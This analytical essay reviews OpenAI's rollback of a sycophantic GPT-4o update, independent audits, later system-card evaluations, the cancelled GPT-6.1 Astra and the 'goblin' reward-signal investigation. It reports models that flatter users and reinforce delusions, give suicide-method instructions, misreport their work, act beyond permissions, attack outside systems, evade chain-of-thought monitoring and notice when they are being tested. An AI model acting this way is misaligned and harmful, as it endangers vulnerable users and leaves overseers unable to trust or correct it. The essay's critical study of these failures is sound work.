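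The rollback withdrew HH's weights, and with them any effects of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward and the other training changes. In NASA's terms, this addressed the proximate cause. The training recipe, the gap in the tests and the habit of letting users' approval outweigh testers' judgment remained, and any of them could have caused problems in the next update. OpenAI didn't present the rollback as a complete fix. It wrote in its first post that it was "actively testing new fixes", and three days later it was still trying to work out what had gone wrong.

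Replacing a model also does not help people who have already acted on its answers. Georgetown Law's technologists asked how OpenAI had told users that some of the replies they received raised safety concerns. A blog post would reach people who follow AI news, but it might not reach someone who had stopped taking their medication and been praised for it by the model.

### Which version came back

Sources disagree about which model OpenAI restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, the version from late March. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, names the November 2024 version, gpt-4o-2024-11-20, without giving a source.

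OpenAI's records support the Times. In its release notes, OpenAI lists updates to GPT-4o on 20 November, 29 January, 27 March and 25 April. In the 29 April entry, the company says it had reverted "the most recent update", which points to a return to the March version. It likewise refers to "the previous GPT‑4o version" in its 2 May post. Returning to the November version would have undone three updates instead of one.

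The version names may explain the mistake. In OpenAI's API, which developers use to access its models, the November version had a dated name, but the March version was available only as chatgpt-4o-latest, a label that OpenAI moves from one version to the next. Someone looking for the last dated version before April could easily have picked November's.

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a model Altman had also called too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG because it didn't want to lose the March gains in maths, science and coding. They cite no source for that motive, but it fits the March release notes, where OpenAI advertised cleaner code and better handling of complicated instructions.

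OpenAI could have gone back to the January version instead. It's unclear whether that would have helped much, because the company has published no sycophancy scores for either version. The February 2025 study found validation in more than half of GPT-4o's messages before GG existed, so the behavior was at least partly older.

GG then seems to have stayed in place for the rest of GPT-4o's time as the default. OpenAI's notes list no new version of GPT-4o between the rollback and the release of GPT-5 in August, only a change to the system prompt on 12 May to make image generation more reliable. OpenAI had promised on 2 May to announce even subtle updates, so the lack of an entry is fairly good evidence that it released no retrained GPT-4o. It's weaker evidence that OpenAI made no other edits to the system prompt, because those are easier to make quietly.

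### Tests of GPT-4o after the rollback

Steven Adler was among the first to check whether the problem had gone away. He published his sycophancy tests on 8 May, when GG was the default again. In his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, he called the results "extremely weird" and wrote that "we're a long way from making AI behave". His findings are a reason to doubt that the rollback had fixed the problem, though they don't show how much of it remained.

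*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed measurement, from an audit in early October that tested how chatbots respond to someone drifting into delusion or conspiracy theories. The audit used 14 opening messages, including one from a user who has slept two hours and takes the lifts stopping at the right floor as a sign. A second language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user for 20 turns, and two research assistants graded every reply.

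The graders scored each instance of a behaviour as 1 (mild), 2 or 3 (strong). The scores in each reply were added together, so a reply with one mild compliment and one extravagant one would score 4 for sycophancy. The researchers averaged these totals over the turns of each conversation, then over the 14 conversations. They tested GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website and through the API.

| Average score per reply | GPT-4o on the website | GPT-4o through the API |
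|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.57 | 6.59 |
| Escalating the story or emotion | 1.73 | 3.01 |
| Sycophancy | 1.66 | 1.98 |
| Harmful advice | 0.44 | 1.12 |
| Pushing back | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.81 | 0.02 |

Even on the website, GPT-4o's score for reinforcing delusions was more than eleven times its score for pushing back. GPT-5 did better, scoring 0.78 for sycophancy on the website. In a conversation about vaccine conspiracies, GPT-4o told the user "You're not imagining a conspiracy" and offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials. It then offered to write a fake internal denial to go with the memo.

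GPT-4o's behaviour also changed as conversations went on. Its referrals to outside help peaked at the fourth turn and then declined. One assistant noted that the model calmed the user and recommended professional help for about five turns, but after the seventh "started to escalate rapidly". A test that stopped after one or two replies would not have shown these changes.

If OpenAI's notes are complete, these figures describe GG. But Willison had warned in March that the model behind the chatgpt-4o-latest label tended to change without notice. GPT-4o's API scores in the audit were about the same as in an earlier run of the same prompts in mid-August, which is some evidence that the model hadn't changed between the two runs.

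The website scores are harder to attribute to GPT-4o because, by the autumn, OpenAI was automatically routing sensitive conversations to GPT-5, even when the user had chosen an older model. Some replies graded as GPT-4o's may therefore have come from GPT-5, which could explain why referrals to help scored 40 times as high on the website as through the API, where Kirgis and colleagues found no sign of this routing. The API scores may be closer to how GPT-4o behaves on its own, but ordinary users never used the model in that form.

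The study has other weaknesses. It covered only fourteen conversations, and the researchers had told the simulated user to let itself be "led into delusional thinking". The two graders agreed only weakly on how sycophantic a reply was (a correlation of 0.21), though they agreed better on harmful and helpful behaviour overall (0.52). The audit is good evidence that GPT-4o still behaved badly with vulnerable users after the rollback, but it can't show how much worse HH would have been, because OpenAI had withdrawn HH months before.

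Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was more willing than OpenAI's o3 to cooperate with misuse, such as requests for drug recipes. Cooperating with misuse is a different fault from flattery, though in both cases the model goes along with the user too easily.

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 Reddit posts and 140,416 comments from July to December 2025 for *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. Users were still complaining about praise at the start of every answer and about a chatbot that approved of deliberately bad business ideas. But the researchers searched for words related to sycophancy, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common the problem was. Users' memories of versions are also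 unreliable. One recalled the April release as objective and thought the flattery began after May, which is almost the reverse of what happened.

### Harm before and after HH

The best-known death linked to ChatGPT in these months was that of Adam Raine, a teenager in California. He had signed up in 2024 for help with schoolwork and began talking to the chatbot about suicide in March 2025. He died on 11 April, 13 days before OpenAI started rolling out the update it later withdrew. If he was using the default model, he was talking to the January version of GPT-4o and then to the March version.

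Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line to him but also discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that its last messages included instructions for a method of suicide. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death in August 2025. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. That weakness may have nothing to do with the thumbs reward, and withdrawing HH would not have fixed it.

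The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people having a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The article doesn't say which version each person was using, but it dates the pattern to "this spring and summer". HH was available for only a few days, so most of the cases probably involved other versions. The emails that Altman received in March can't have been about HH, because it hadn't been released yet.

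None of this proves that ChatGPT caused the crises. People who are becoming manic or delusional may talk to a chatbot more because they are ill, and reporters look for striking cases rather than a representative sample. HH could also have made existing problems worse during the short time it was in use. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Mowshowitz wrote that he thought the update had made reinforced delusions "way worse" but that "the pattern isn't new". He had no figures and said he would love to know how often it happened.

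OpenAI didn't know either. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. It made an estimate only after releasing GPT-5. In a sample of conversations, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 of 800 million users. Many of them would presumably have been ill without ChatGPT, so this isn't a count of people it harmed. There is no comparable figure for HH or GG.

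OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by late November 2025, and Florida and eight other states have since brought their own cases. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths, so the claim that it did remains an allegation, even where the messages are on record.

### Was going back to GG enough?

The rollback is easy to defend as an emergency step. OpenAI needed a replacement within hours, and GG had already been the default for four weeks, so its faults were at least familiar. A hastily retrained model would have carried new risks. Returning to the January version would have removed useful improvements for everyone, and there was no published evidence that it flattered people less. The prompt edit was also sensible, because it took almost no effort and covered the day or so that the rollback needed.

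The choice of GG is harder to defend given how long it stayed in use. HH was live for about four days, while GG then served as the default for roughly another 100, until GPT-5 replaced it. If both had the same number of users, HH would have had to do harm at 25 times GG's daily rate to do as much in total. Nobody has measured either rate, and HH may have been far worse per conversation. But a factor of 25 is large enough to suggest that the choice of GG mattered more than how quickly OpenAI removed HH.

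Public complaints were also a poor guide to whether the problem was over. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated HH. Such users notice absurd praise and post it. Someone who believes a chatbot has revealed a hidden truth is less likely to complain, and GG could keep encouraging that person without producing an embarrassing screenshot. Georgetown Law's technologists warned that more skilful sycophancy would be harder to detect. They also quote Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, who told Fortune that a full solution would need "more substantial changes to how models are developed and trained".

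Much of the evidence against GG came later. The Raine family sued in August, the audit took place in October and the Times published its count in November. By mid-May, OpenAI had the March emails, Altman's verdict on the last two updates and Adler's odd results. That was probably not enough to justify withdrawing a second model immediately, but it was enough to justify running the same sycophancy tests on the January, March and April versions. Those tests would have shown how much of the problem the rollback had removed and whether going back one more version was worth the loss in coding performance.

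## The promised process changes and what became of them

When OpenAI rolled back the GPT-4o update, its release process still had no test for sycophancy. In its 2 May post, OpenAI promised to add one and listed six changes to how it approves updates. Some promises were firmer than others. The company wrote "we commit to blocking launches" over behaviour problems, but it planned an extra round of volunteer testing only "in some cases". It set no deadlines and put nobody by name in charge of any of the six changes, although the National Patient Safety Foundation's guide recommends naming one person for each action.

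The table gives the later evidence on each promise, much of it from system cards, the safety-testing reports that OpenAI publishes with its models. "Unclear" means that the system cards are inconclusive. The last column rates each promise on the action hierarchy used in hospitals.

| Promise of 2 May 2025 | Later evidence | Record | Strength as a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let behaviour problems block a launch | OpenAI cancelled a model over deception in September 2026, but released others with smaller known faults | Partly kept | Intermediate |
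| Add an opt-in "alpha" test in some cases | System cards mostly report test results, not who tried a model early | Unclear | Intermediate |
| Give hands-on testing more weight | One known case of human review, which excused a bad score | Unclear | Weaker |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | New tests for sycophancy, emotional reliance and mental health | Kept | Intermediate |
| Measure how well models follow the Model Spec | Tests of some rules, including those for teenagers | Partly kept | Intermediate |
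| Announce even subtle updates, with their limitations | Published reports on small updates, one of them 24 days late | Partly kept | Weaker |

None of the six promises reaches the top level of the hierarchy, where the design of a process makes the wrong action impossible. The first would if a failed test automatically stopped a release. But as OpenAI worded it, people at the company still decide how bad a result has to be to stop one, and they could decide differently when a launch is urgent.

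### The sycophancy score in GPT-5

OpenAI acted first on the promise about evaluations. On 7 August 2025 it released GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI took conversations resembling real use, scored each of the model's responses for sycophancy, and used that score as a reward signal in training.

This addresses the training fault quite directly. In the earlier invented example, with 40% of the weight on user ratings, the flattering answer earned 0.72 and the candid one 0.68. Suppose a grader now gives them sycophancy scores of 0.6 and 0.1, and training subtracts those scores with a weight of s:

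candid: 0.68 − 0.1s

flattering: 0.72 − 0.6s

The totals are equal when s is 0.08, and at any higher weight the candid answer scores higher. A company can therefore keep rewarding users' approval and still discourage flattery, as long as its grader can detect it. The card's description of training doesn't mention the thumbs-up reward, so it's unclear whether OpenAI removed it or offset it. OpenAI still used users' preferences to train one part of GPT-5, the router that chooses which model answers a message.

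OpenAI reported results for two versions. The model called gpt-5-main is fast and answers most questions, while gpt-5-thinking reasons at length about harder ones.

| Model | Sycophancy score on fixed prompts (lower is better) | Change in prevalence in early A/B tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | Baseline |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 | −69% for free users, −75% for paid users |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 | Not reported |

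On the fixed prompts, the sycophancy score was 64% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o, and 72% lower for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI chose prompts that could provoke a bad response, so GPT-4o's score of 0.145 doesn't measure how often its ordinary answers were sycophantic. The card doesn't explain the scale or give the number of prompts.

The A/B figures are more informative about everyday use because they come from a random sample of responses to real users. In the National Patient Safety Foundation's terms, they are an outcome measure, whereas adding a test to the release process is only a process measure. But the figures are relative. A 69% fall would leave about 1.6% of GPT-4o's answers sycophantic if the starting rate was 5%, and about 6% if it was 20%. The higher figure would still mean many sycophantic answers for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

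The baseline is "the most recent GPT-4o model", which was probably GG, because OpenAI had withdrawn HH more than three months before. The figures don't show how GPT-5 compares with HH, the version that caused the scandal. In one way the comparison with GG is more useful, since ChatGPT's users were moving from GG to GPT-5. The 0.145 is also the closest thing to an official measurement of the sycophancy that remained after the rollback. But without a score for HH, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the rollback removed most of the sycophancy or a small part of it.

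A more serious weakness is that OpenAI built both the training signal and the test, and the card doesn't say whether the same grader produced both sets of scores. If it did, a model could have learned to avoid what the grader counts as sycophancy while keeping forms that it misses. The April update had a similar problem, because OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both as a reward and to judge the result. Measuring real traffic shows that GPT-5 learned more than how to handle a fixed list of prompts, but it doesn't address the sycophancy that the grader misses.

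An independent audit by Kirgis and colleagues also found a drop in sycophancy, but suggests it was smaller. GPT-5's average sycophancy score on the ChatGPT website was 53% lower than GPT-4o's, though the audit's weaknesses make that comparison rough.

In their 2026 experiment, Naveed and Fain tested a later model, GPT-5.4-mini. Under pressure from a user, it was right 22 percentage points more often with a system prompt that put accuracy first than with no special instructions. Giving way under pressure differs from praising a bad plan as genius, and this was one of OpenAI's smaller models. Still, if a few lines of instructions could improve its accuracy that much, OpenAI had left plenty of sycophancy in the model's default behaviour a year after the rollback.

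### Tests for distress and dependence

The sycophancy score didn't cover everything that had worried people about GPT-4o. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI wrote that it was still researching emotional dependency and mental distress, which it described as hard to measure, partly because such conversations seemed to be rare. It released GPT-5 without finished tests for either.

The tests came with the 3 October update to ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 mental health experts helped OpenAI prepare the update. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the one from 15 August. Another language model graded the answers, and each score is the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's rules.

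| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Self-harm, user shows intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |

The mental health test covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, so its cases resemble the April message about radio signals in the walls. On these difficult cases, nearly 73% of the August version's answers broke the rules, compared with about 7% of the October version's.

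The improvement is so large partly because OpenAI based the tests on cases where its existing models did badly. If two equally good models each failed on a random 1% of messages, a test made only of the first model's failures would give the first model a score of 0 and the second a score of 0.99. OpenAI's tests were less extreme, but the company warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Its other estimate, that the update cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%, is probably a better guide to how much changed.

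OpenAI ran the two new tests on the August version only in retrospect. For seven weeks, ChatGPT's default model had a weakness that the company had no finished test to detect. Similarly, in April OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy and research under way, but nothing in its release process addressed it. In October, however, the company found the fault with its own measurements, corrected it, and published a number that reflected poorly on its earlier release.

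The updated model also did slightly worse on a test of short factual questions, where its rate of false answers rose from 0.49 to 0.52. The increase may be noise, but it illustrates why a rule that no model may get worse at anything wouldn't be workable.

### What happened to the sycophancy score

OpenAI kept developing the tests for vulnerable users. In its card for GPT-5.1, it explained that the offline tests typically use very long conversations, with bad answers from older models inserted into the earlier turns. The model being tested has to recover from a conversation that has gone wrong, which is harder than answering a fresh question. Because the earlier turns are fixed, these tests can't show whether a model would lead a conversation astray by itself.

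By March 2026 OpenAI had a way to test the model's behavior over long conversations. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a simulated user talks at length with the model about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm, responding each time to what the model has just written. The grader checks every reply instead of only the last one. Such a test could have caught GPT-4o's habit, seen in the audit by Kirgis and colleagues, of recommending professional help for a few turns and then joining in with the user's delusion.

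In its card for GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI gave scores for three successive versions of its fast model:

| Version | Mental health test with a simulated user | Emotional reliance test with a simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.832 | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 1.000 | 0.952 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.985 | 0.992 |

These scores are shares of messages, so they look better than shares of conversations would. In conversations with 20 replies, a score of 0.832 means an average of more than three bad replies per conversation, and 0.985 means about one bad reply in every three conversations. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, so real conversations should go better.

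The sycophancy score, meanwhile, disappeared. The GPT-5.4 Thinking card doesn't report one, and neither do the safety and alignment results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's most capable model at its release on 3 September 2026. The safety sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) have no heading for sycophancy, though the latter has one for mental health.

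The explanation may be innocent. OpenAI often retires tests that its models have come to pass easily, and it may still measure sycophancy internally. It may also regard emotional reliance and mental health as the most important parts of the problem, which would be defensible, since a bad business plan doesn't put anyone's life at risk. But the newer tests cover people in distress or at risk of dependence, and the person with the idea for a soggy cereal cafe was neither. A 2026 model could have started calling every idea brilliant again without changing these published scores.

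The gap also makes the record hard for outsiders to judge, because they can compare GPT-4o with GPT-5 on OpenAI's measure but can't extend the comparison to GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, criticised the GPT-5.5 card more generally as "stingy" and "pro forma" next to Anthropic's much longer reports.

OpenAI's fifth promise, to measure how well models follow the Model Spec, has a similarly uneven record. The GPT-6 Astra card reports tests of the Spec's principles for users under 18, in six categories that include emotional reliance and eating disorders. It also reports new tests of whether the model respects restrictions and reports its work honestly. OpenAI now also trains its models on many worked examples of the Spec's principles. This is far more than the company had in April 2025, but the tests cover only particular rules that OpenAI chose, and none of the published results covers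 the rule against flattery.

### Testers, volunteers and announcements

The promise to value hands-on testing more is the hardest to check because it concerns how much weight managers give testers' opinions. The best evidence would be a case in which testers' doubts stopped the release of a model that had scored well.

The lesson of April was that human judgement should sometimes overrule a good test result. The GPT-5 card describes something closer to the reverse, in which people used their judgement to discount a bad one. On tests of disallowed content, gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o in two categories, threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's researchers read the failures in the second category and judged them low in severity, and the company released the model while promising improvements. Reading the answers was sensible, and the researchers may well have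 been right.

The alpha phase could have helped in April, because volunteers who give direct feedback can write "this is embarrassing" instead of pressing a button. The users who complained most loudly about HH are also the sort of people who sign up for early versions. The phase would have been less useful for the more dangerous cases, because the people affected were less likely to complain.

OpenAI's announcements have become fuller since April 2025, when the company described a major change in personality in one paragraph. Its web page *Deployment safety* now lists reports on quite minor releases, such as a 29 October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna. The GPT-6 Astra card has a log of later corrections, including one to health scores from a misconfigured test. The company has not always been quick, though. It published the test results for the October 2025 update 24 days after the update. Announcements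 can't prevent a bad release, but mainly help outsiders notice one sooner and connect a change in behaviour with its cause.

### Models released with known faults

The first promise was the most important, because better tests achieve little if a bad result doesn't stop a launch. OpenAI named "hallucination, deception, reliability, and personality" as problems that could block a launch, and said it would act on imperfect measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

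Five weeks later, OpenAI withdrew another update, a version of its small reasoning model o4-mini. According to its release notes for 6 June 2025, it had deployed this version less than a week earlier to improve the length of answers. Its automated monitoring then detected an increase in content flags, the warnings that safety software attaches to messages that may break the rules. The GPT-4o problem, by contrast, had come to light through screenshots shared over a weekend. The faulty o4-mini version had still reached users, so the case is evidence of better monitoring after launch, but not of better screening before it.

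Several later models went out with faults that OpenAI knew about and disclosed:

| Model | Known fault at release | OpenAI's reasoning or response |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main (August 2025) | Worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation | Judged the sexual content low in severity and promised improvements in both |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Slightly worse on mental health than the October 2025 version | Still better than the August version |
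| GPT-5.3 Instant | Worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on disallowed content | Saw no increase in bad answers about self-harm in online trials and continued monitoring |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's | Behaved better overall, and OpenAI extended its monitoring |

The Decoder noticed the decline in GPT-5.3 Instant, along with a slightly lower score on health questions. Of the four releases, this one is the most interesting for the 2025 promise because OpenAI set reassuring results from an online trial against weaker results from its offline tests. In April 2025 the company had also trusted a trial with users over another kind of evidence. The comparison is only partly fair, because in 2026 OpenAI was looking at how often the model gave harmful answers, and in 2025 at how much people liked it. In 2026 it also acknowledged that the online and offline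 results differed and said it would investigate.

Releasing a model with a known fault doesn't necessarily break the promise. Every card compares models on many tests, and some scores will fall by chance. The October addendum has 13 categories of disallowed content. If a new model were exactly as safe as the old one, and each category independently had a 5% chance of showing a false decline, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. A company that withheld an update whenever any score fell would hold back about half of its harmless updates.

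The usual solution is to decide in advance how large a decline is too large. OpenAI does something similar for dangerous capabilities. For example, the GPT-6 Astra card lists numerical thresholds for tests of biological knowledge, and a model that reaches the relevant level needs stronger safeguards. For mental health, emotional reliance and deception, the cards give scores but no pass mark. Georgetown Law's technologists asked in July 2025 what score a model has to reach, and OpenAI has still not given a public answer for behaviour.

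The GPT-5.4 card comes closest to setting a rule for acting on test results. Before that release, OpenAI took real conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and automatically labelled the results for several kinds of deception. It used these estimates mainly to check for worrying declines. The company wrote that if it had seen a larger decline, it "would investigate further" and judge the model more cautiously. This is an improvement on 2025, when OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress, but it doesn't commit the company to a particular decision.

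The judgement can be hard, as it was with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Astra was better than its predecessors at controlling what it wrote there, and when OpenAI's testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. But it also behaved better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company, the monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI concluded that the better behaviour outweighed the greater difficulty of monitoring the model.

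Poorer visibility makes the evidence of better behaviour less reliable. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41–51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo had only three days, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. A test that can block a launch protects users only if the model behaves the same way after passing it. Steven Adler raised a narrower version of this concern in 2025, when he worried that a model might learn to avoid sycophancy only where a test would catch it.

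### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

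*OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) quotes a description of the model's two faults from the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story. The model was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. However, it had become less lazy. Jain told the Journal there was a trade-off between staying within the limits of a task and persisting when the work became difficult. In Pearl's view, OpenAI had a faulty product and, to its credit, didn't ship it.

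This is the strongest evidence that behaviour can block a launch at OpenAI. Deception was on the list of blocking concerns in May 2025, and sixteen months later poor results on tests for it helped stop the release of a flagship model. The decision also had drawbacks for OpenAI. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that it came the day before the company's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. A company that didn't take the rule seriously would have found reasons to release the model, especially since its faults sound fairly ordinary.

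It's much less clear that the 2025 promise caused the decision. Pearl and Jackson don't mention the promise, and neither does Jain in the remarks they report. A more recent event is a plausible cause. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI models working on very difficult hacking exercises attacked systems outside the exercises, which the company calls the Hugging Face incident. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI responded with strict new controls, then added alignment evaluations that could block a model before it was widely used within the company. Jackson connects the cancellation to other recent decisions by OpenAI to pause work on models over similar concerns.

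Jain told reporters that development should be safe both inside the company and when OpenAI releases a model to users, which fits this newer line of policy better than it fits the lessons of GPT-4o's flattery. NASA's counterfactual test supports the same conclusion. Even if OpenAI had never published its May 2025 post, in the autumn of 2026 it would very likely still have cancelled a model that deceived users and exceeded its authority, when its agents' break-ins were already in the news. The promise may have contributed by establishing that the safety review should cover behaviour. Internal documents might show whether it did.

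OpenAI also had different evidence in this case than in April 2025. According to Jackson, GPT-6.1 Astra scored poorly on alignment tests. The April update scored well and trial users liked it, and the only warning came from people who thought something was off. OpenAI's promise is harder to keep when it means blocking a model that passes its tests and pleases users because of a qualitative doubt than when the model fails a test.

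The faults also differed in how much users minded them. People who use an AI agent for work soon object if it lies about finishing a task, so OpenAI's commercial interests and its safety rules were roughly aligned. Flattery is harder for a company to give up, because many users like it and some return more often for it. An agent that acts without asking is somewhere in between. Users may find it pleasantly efficient until it deletes something, and to that extent the decision did put caution ahead of something they might have enjoyed.

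OpenAI's decision to release a model seems to depend on how it compares with the previous model, as well as on any fixed standard. GPT-6 Astra had its own problems with authorisation when OpenAI released it. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, it exceeded its permitted limits and carried out malicious actions, such as attacks on open-source software, in 60 of 499 runs where the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra, which did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's tests of deception and respect for restrictions, but held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse than its predecessors on both.

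A relative bar like this would probably have stopped HH if OpenAI had measured sycophancy, because HH was noticeably worse than GG. It would not have stopped GG if the January version was equally sycophantic. A fault that every version shares, or one that grows slightly with each update, can pass this comparison indefinitely.

Jackson approves of the decision but objects that OpenAI made it itself. The company has a financial interest in having the best model on the market, and its competitors may not show the same restraint. It also plans to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so outsiders have to trust it to correct the faults. The check still depends on the people it is supposed to restrain. OpenAI could make the first promise much stronger, without waiting for a regulator, by publishing the scores that led it to stop GPT-6.1 Astra and the scores the model would have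 needed to pass.

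## The goblin investigation of 2026 as a comparison

OpenAI has published much more evidence about a less serious fault, its models' habit of mentioning goblins, than about the sycophancy. On 29 April 2026, a year to the day after its first explanation of the GPT-4o update, the company published *Where the goblins came from*, which traces the habit to a reward signal. OpenAI had also partly attributed the 2025 sycophancy to a reward signal, so the two explanations are fairly easy to compare.

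The models had started using goblins, gremlins and similar creatures as metaphors, often for problems. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT wouldn't stop talking about 'goblins'* quotes a coding answer: "Don't leave this performance goblin unattended."

### From a complaint to a reward signal

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find the increases especially alarming.

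Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reports complaints that "goblin" was turning up in "almost every conversation". OpenAI investigated again and found that the mentions were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the optional personalities that let users choose ChatGPT's tone. Its system prompt called for "playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

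OpenAI took the clustering as evidence that the models hadn't simply picked up an internet trend, which should have spread more evenly. By itself, this is weak evidence, since people who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk more about fantasy games. The company already suspected its personality training, and it next ran a better test. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher.

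OpenAI didn't give the number of datasets, but the percentage implies at least 21, the smallest number that can produce 76.2% (16 of 21). If the reward were equally likely to favour or disfavour creature words in each dataset, and the datasets were independent, it would favour them in at least 16 of 21 about 1.3% of the time. The result is therefore unlikely to be luck, but OpenAI also examined other reward signals, which made it more likely that one would stand out by chance.

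The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, so OpenAI still had to explain why the model mentioned goblins without it. It tracked mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, a rise from 1% to 4% of answers with the prompt might accompany a rise from 0.01% to 0.04% without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

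It also described how the habit could feed itself:

1. The reward favours playful answers, and some of them contain creature words.
2. Reinforcement learning makes those words more common in the model's answers.
3. OpenAI uses some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. The model learns from these examples to use the words even more readily.

The company found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

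Researchers have seen a rewarded style spread in this way elsewhere. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learning to write software tools earned higher rewards for code with helper functions. By the sixth training step, it was writing elaborate helpers in tools whose declared name no longer matched any function in the code. The fault was hard to see in the overall reward because the same style had accompanied correct code earlier in training.

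### Comparing the two explanations

The table compares how OpenAI explained the training fault in each case.

| Question | Sycophancy, May 2025 | Goblins, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI identify the signal? | Named the user-ratings reward as one of several suspected changes | Named the Nerdy reward |
| Did it measure the signal's effect? | No figures | How often the reward favoured creature words, but not by how much |
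| Did it test rival explanations? | None reported | Compared personalities, then answers with and without the Nerdy prompt |
| Did it explain the spread? | Suggested that the changes had combined to weaken the primary reward | Transfer in training, then reuse of the model's answers |
| Did it show that the fix worked? | No sycophancy score after the rollback | Mentions fell when Nerdy ended, then rose in GPT-5.5 |

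The goblin explanation is at least somewhat better on every row. In 2025 readers had to trust OpenAI's account of the effects of the ratings reward, but a year later the company published measurements that outsiders could dispute.

In *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, the blogger andreeabogdanovici objected that OpenAI gave no absolute rates or confidence intervals. A 175% rise could mean that the word went from 4 answers in a million to 11 in a million, or from 4 in a hundred to 11 in a hundred. The blogger also asked how much the Nerdy prompt, the reward, the recycled data, and users who had started to imitate the model each contributed to the effect.

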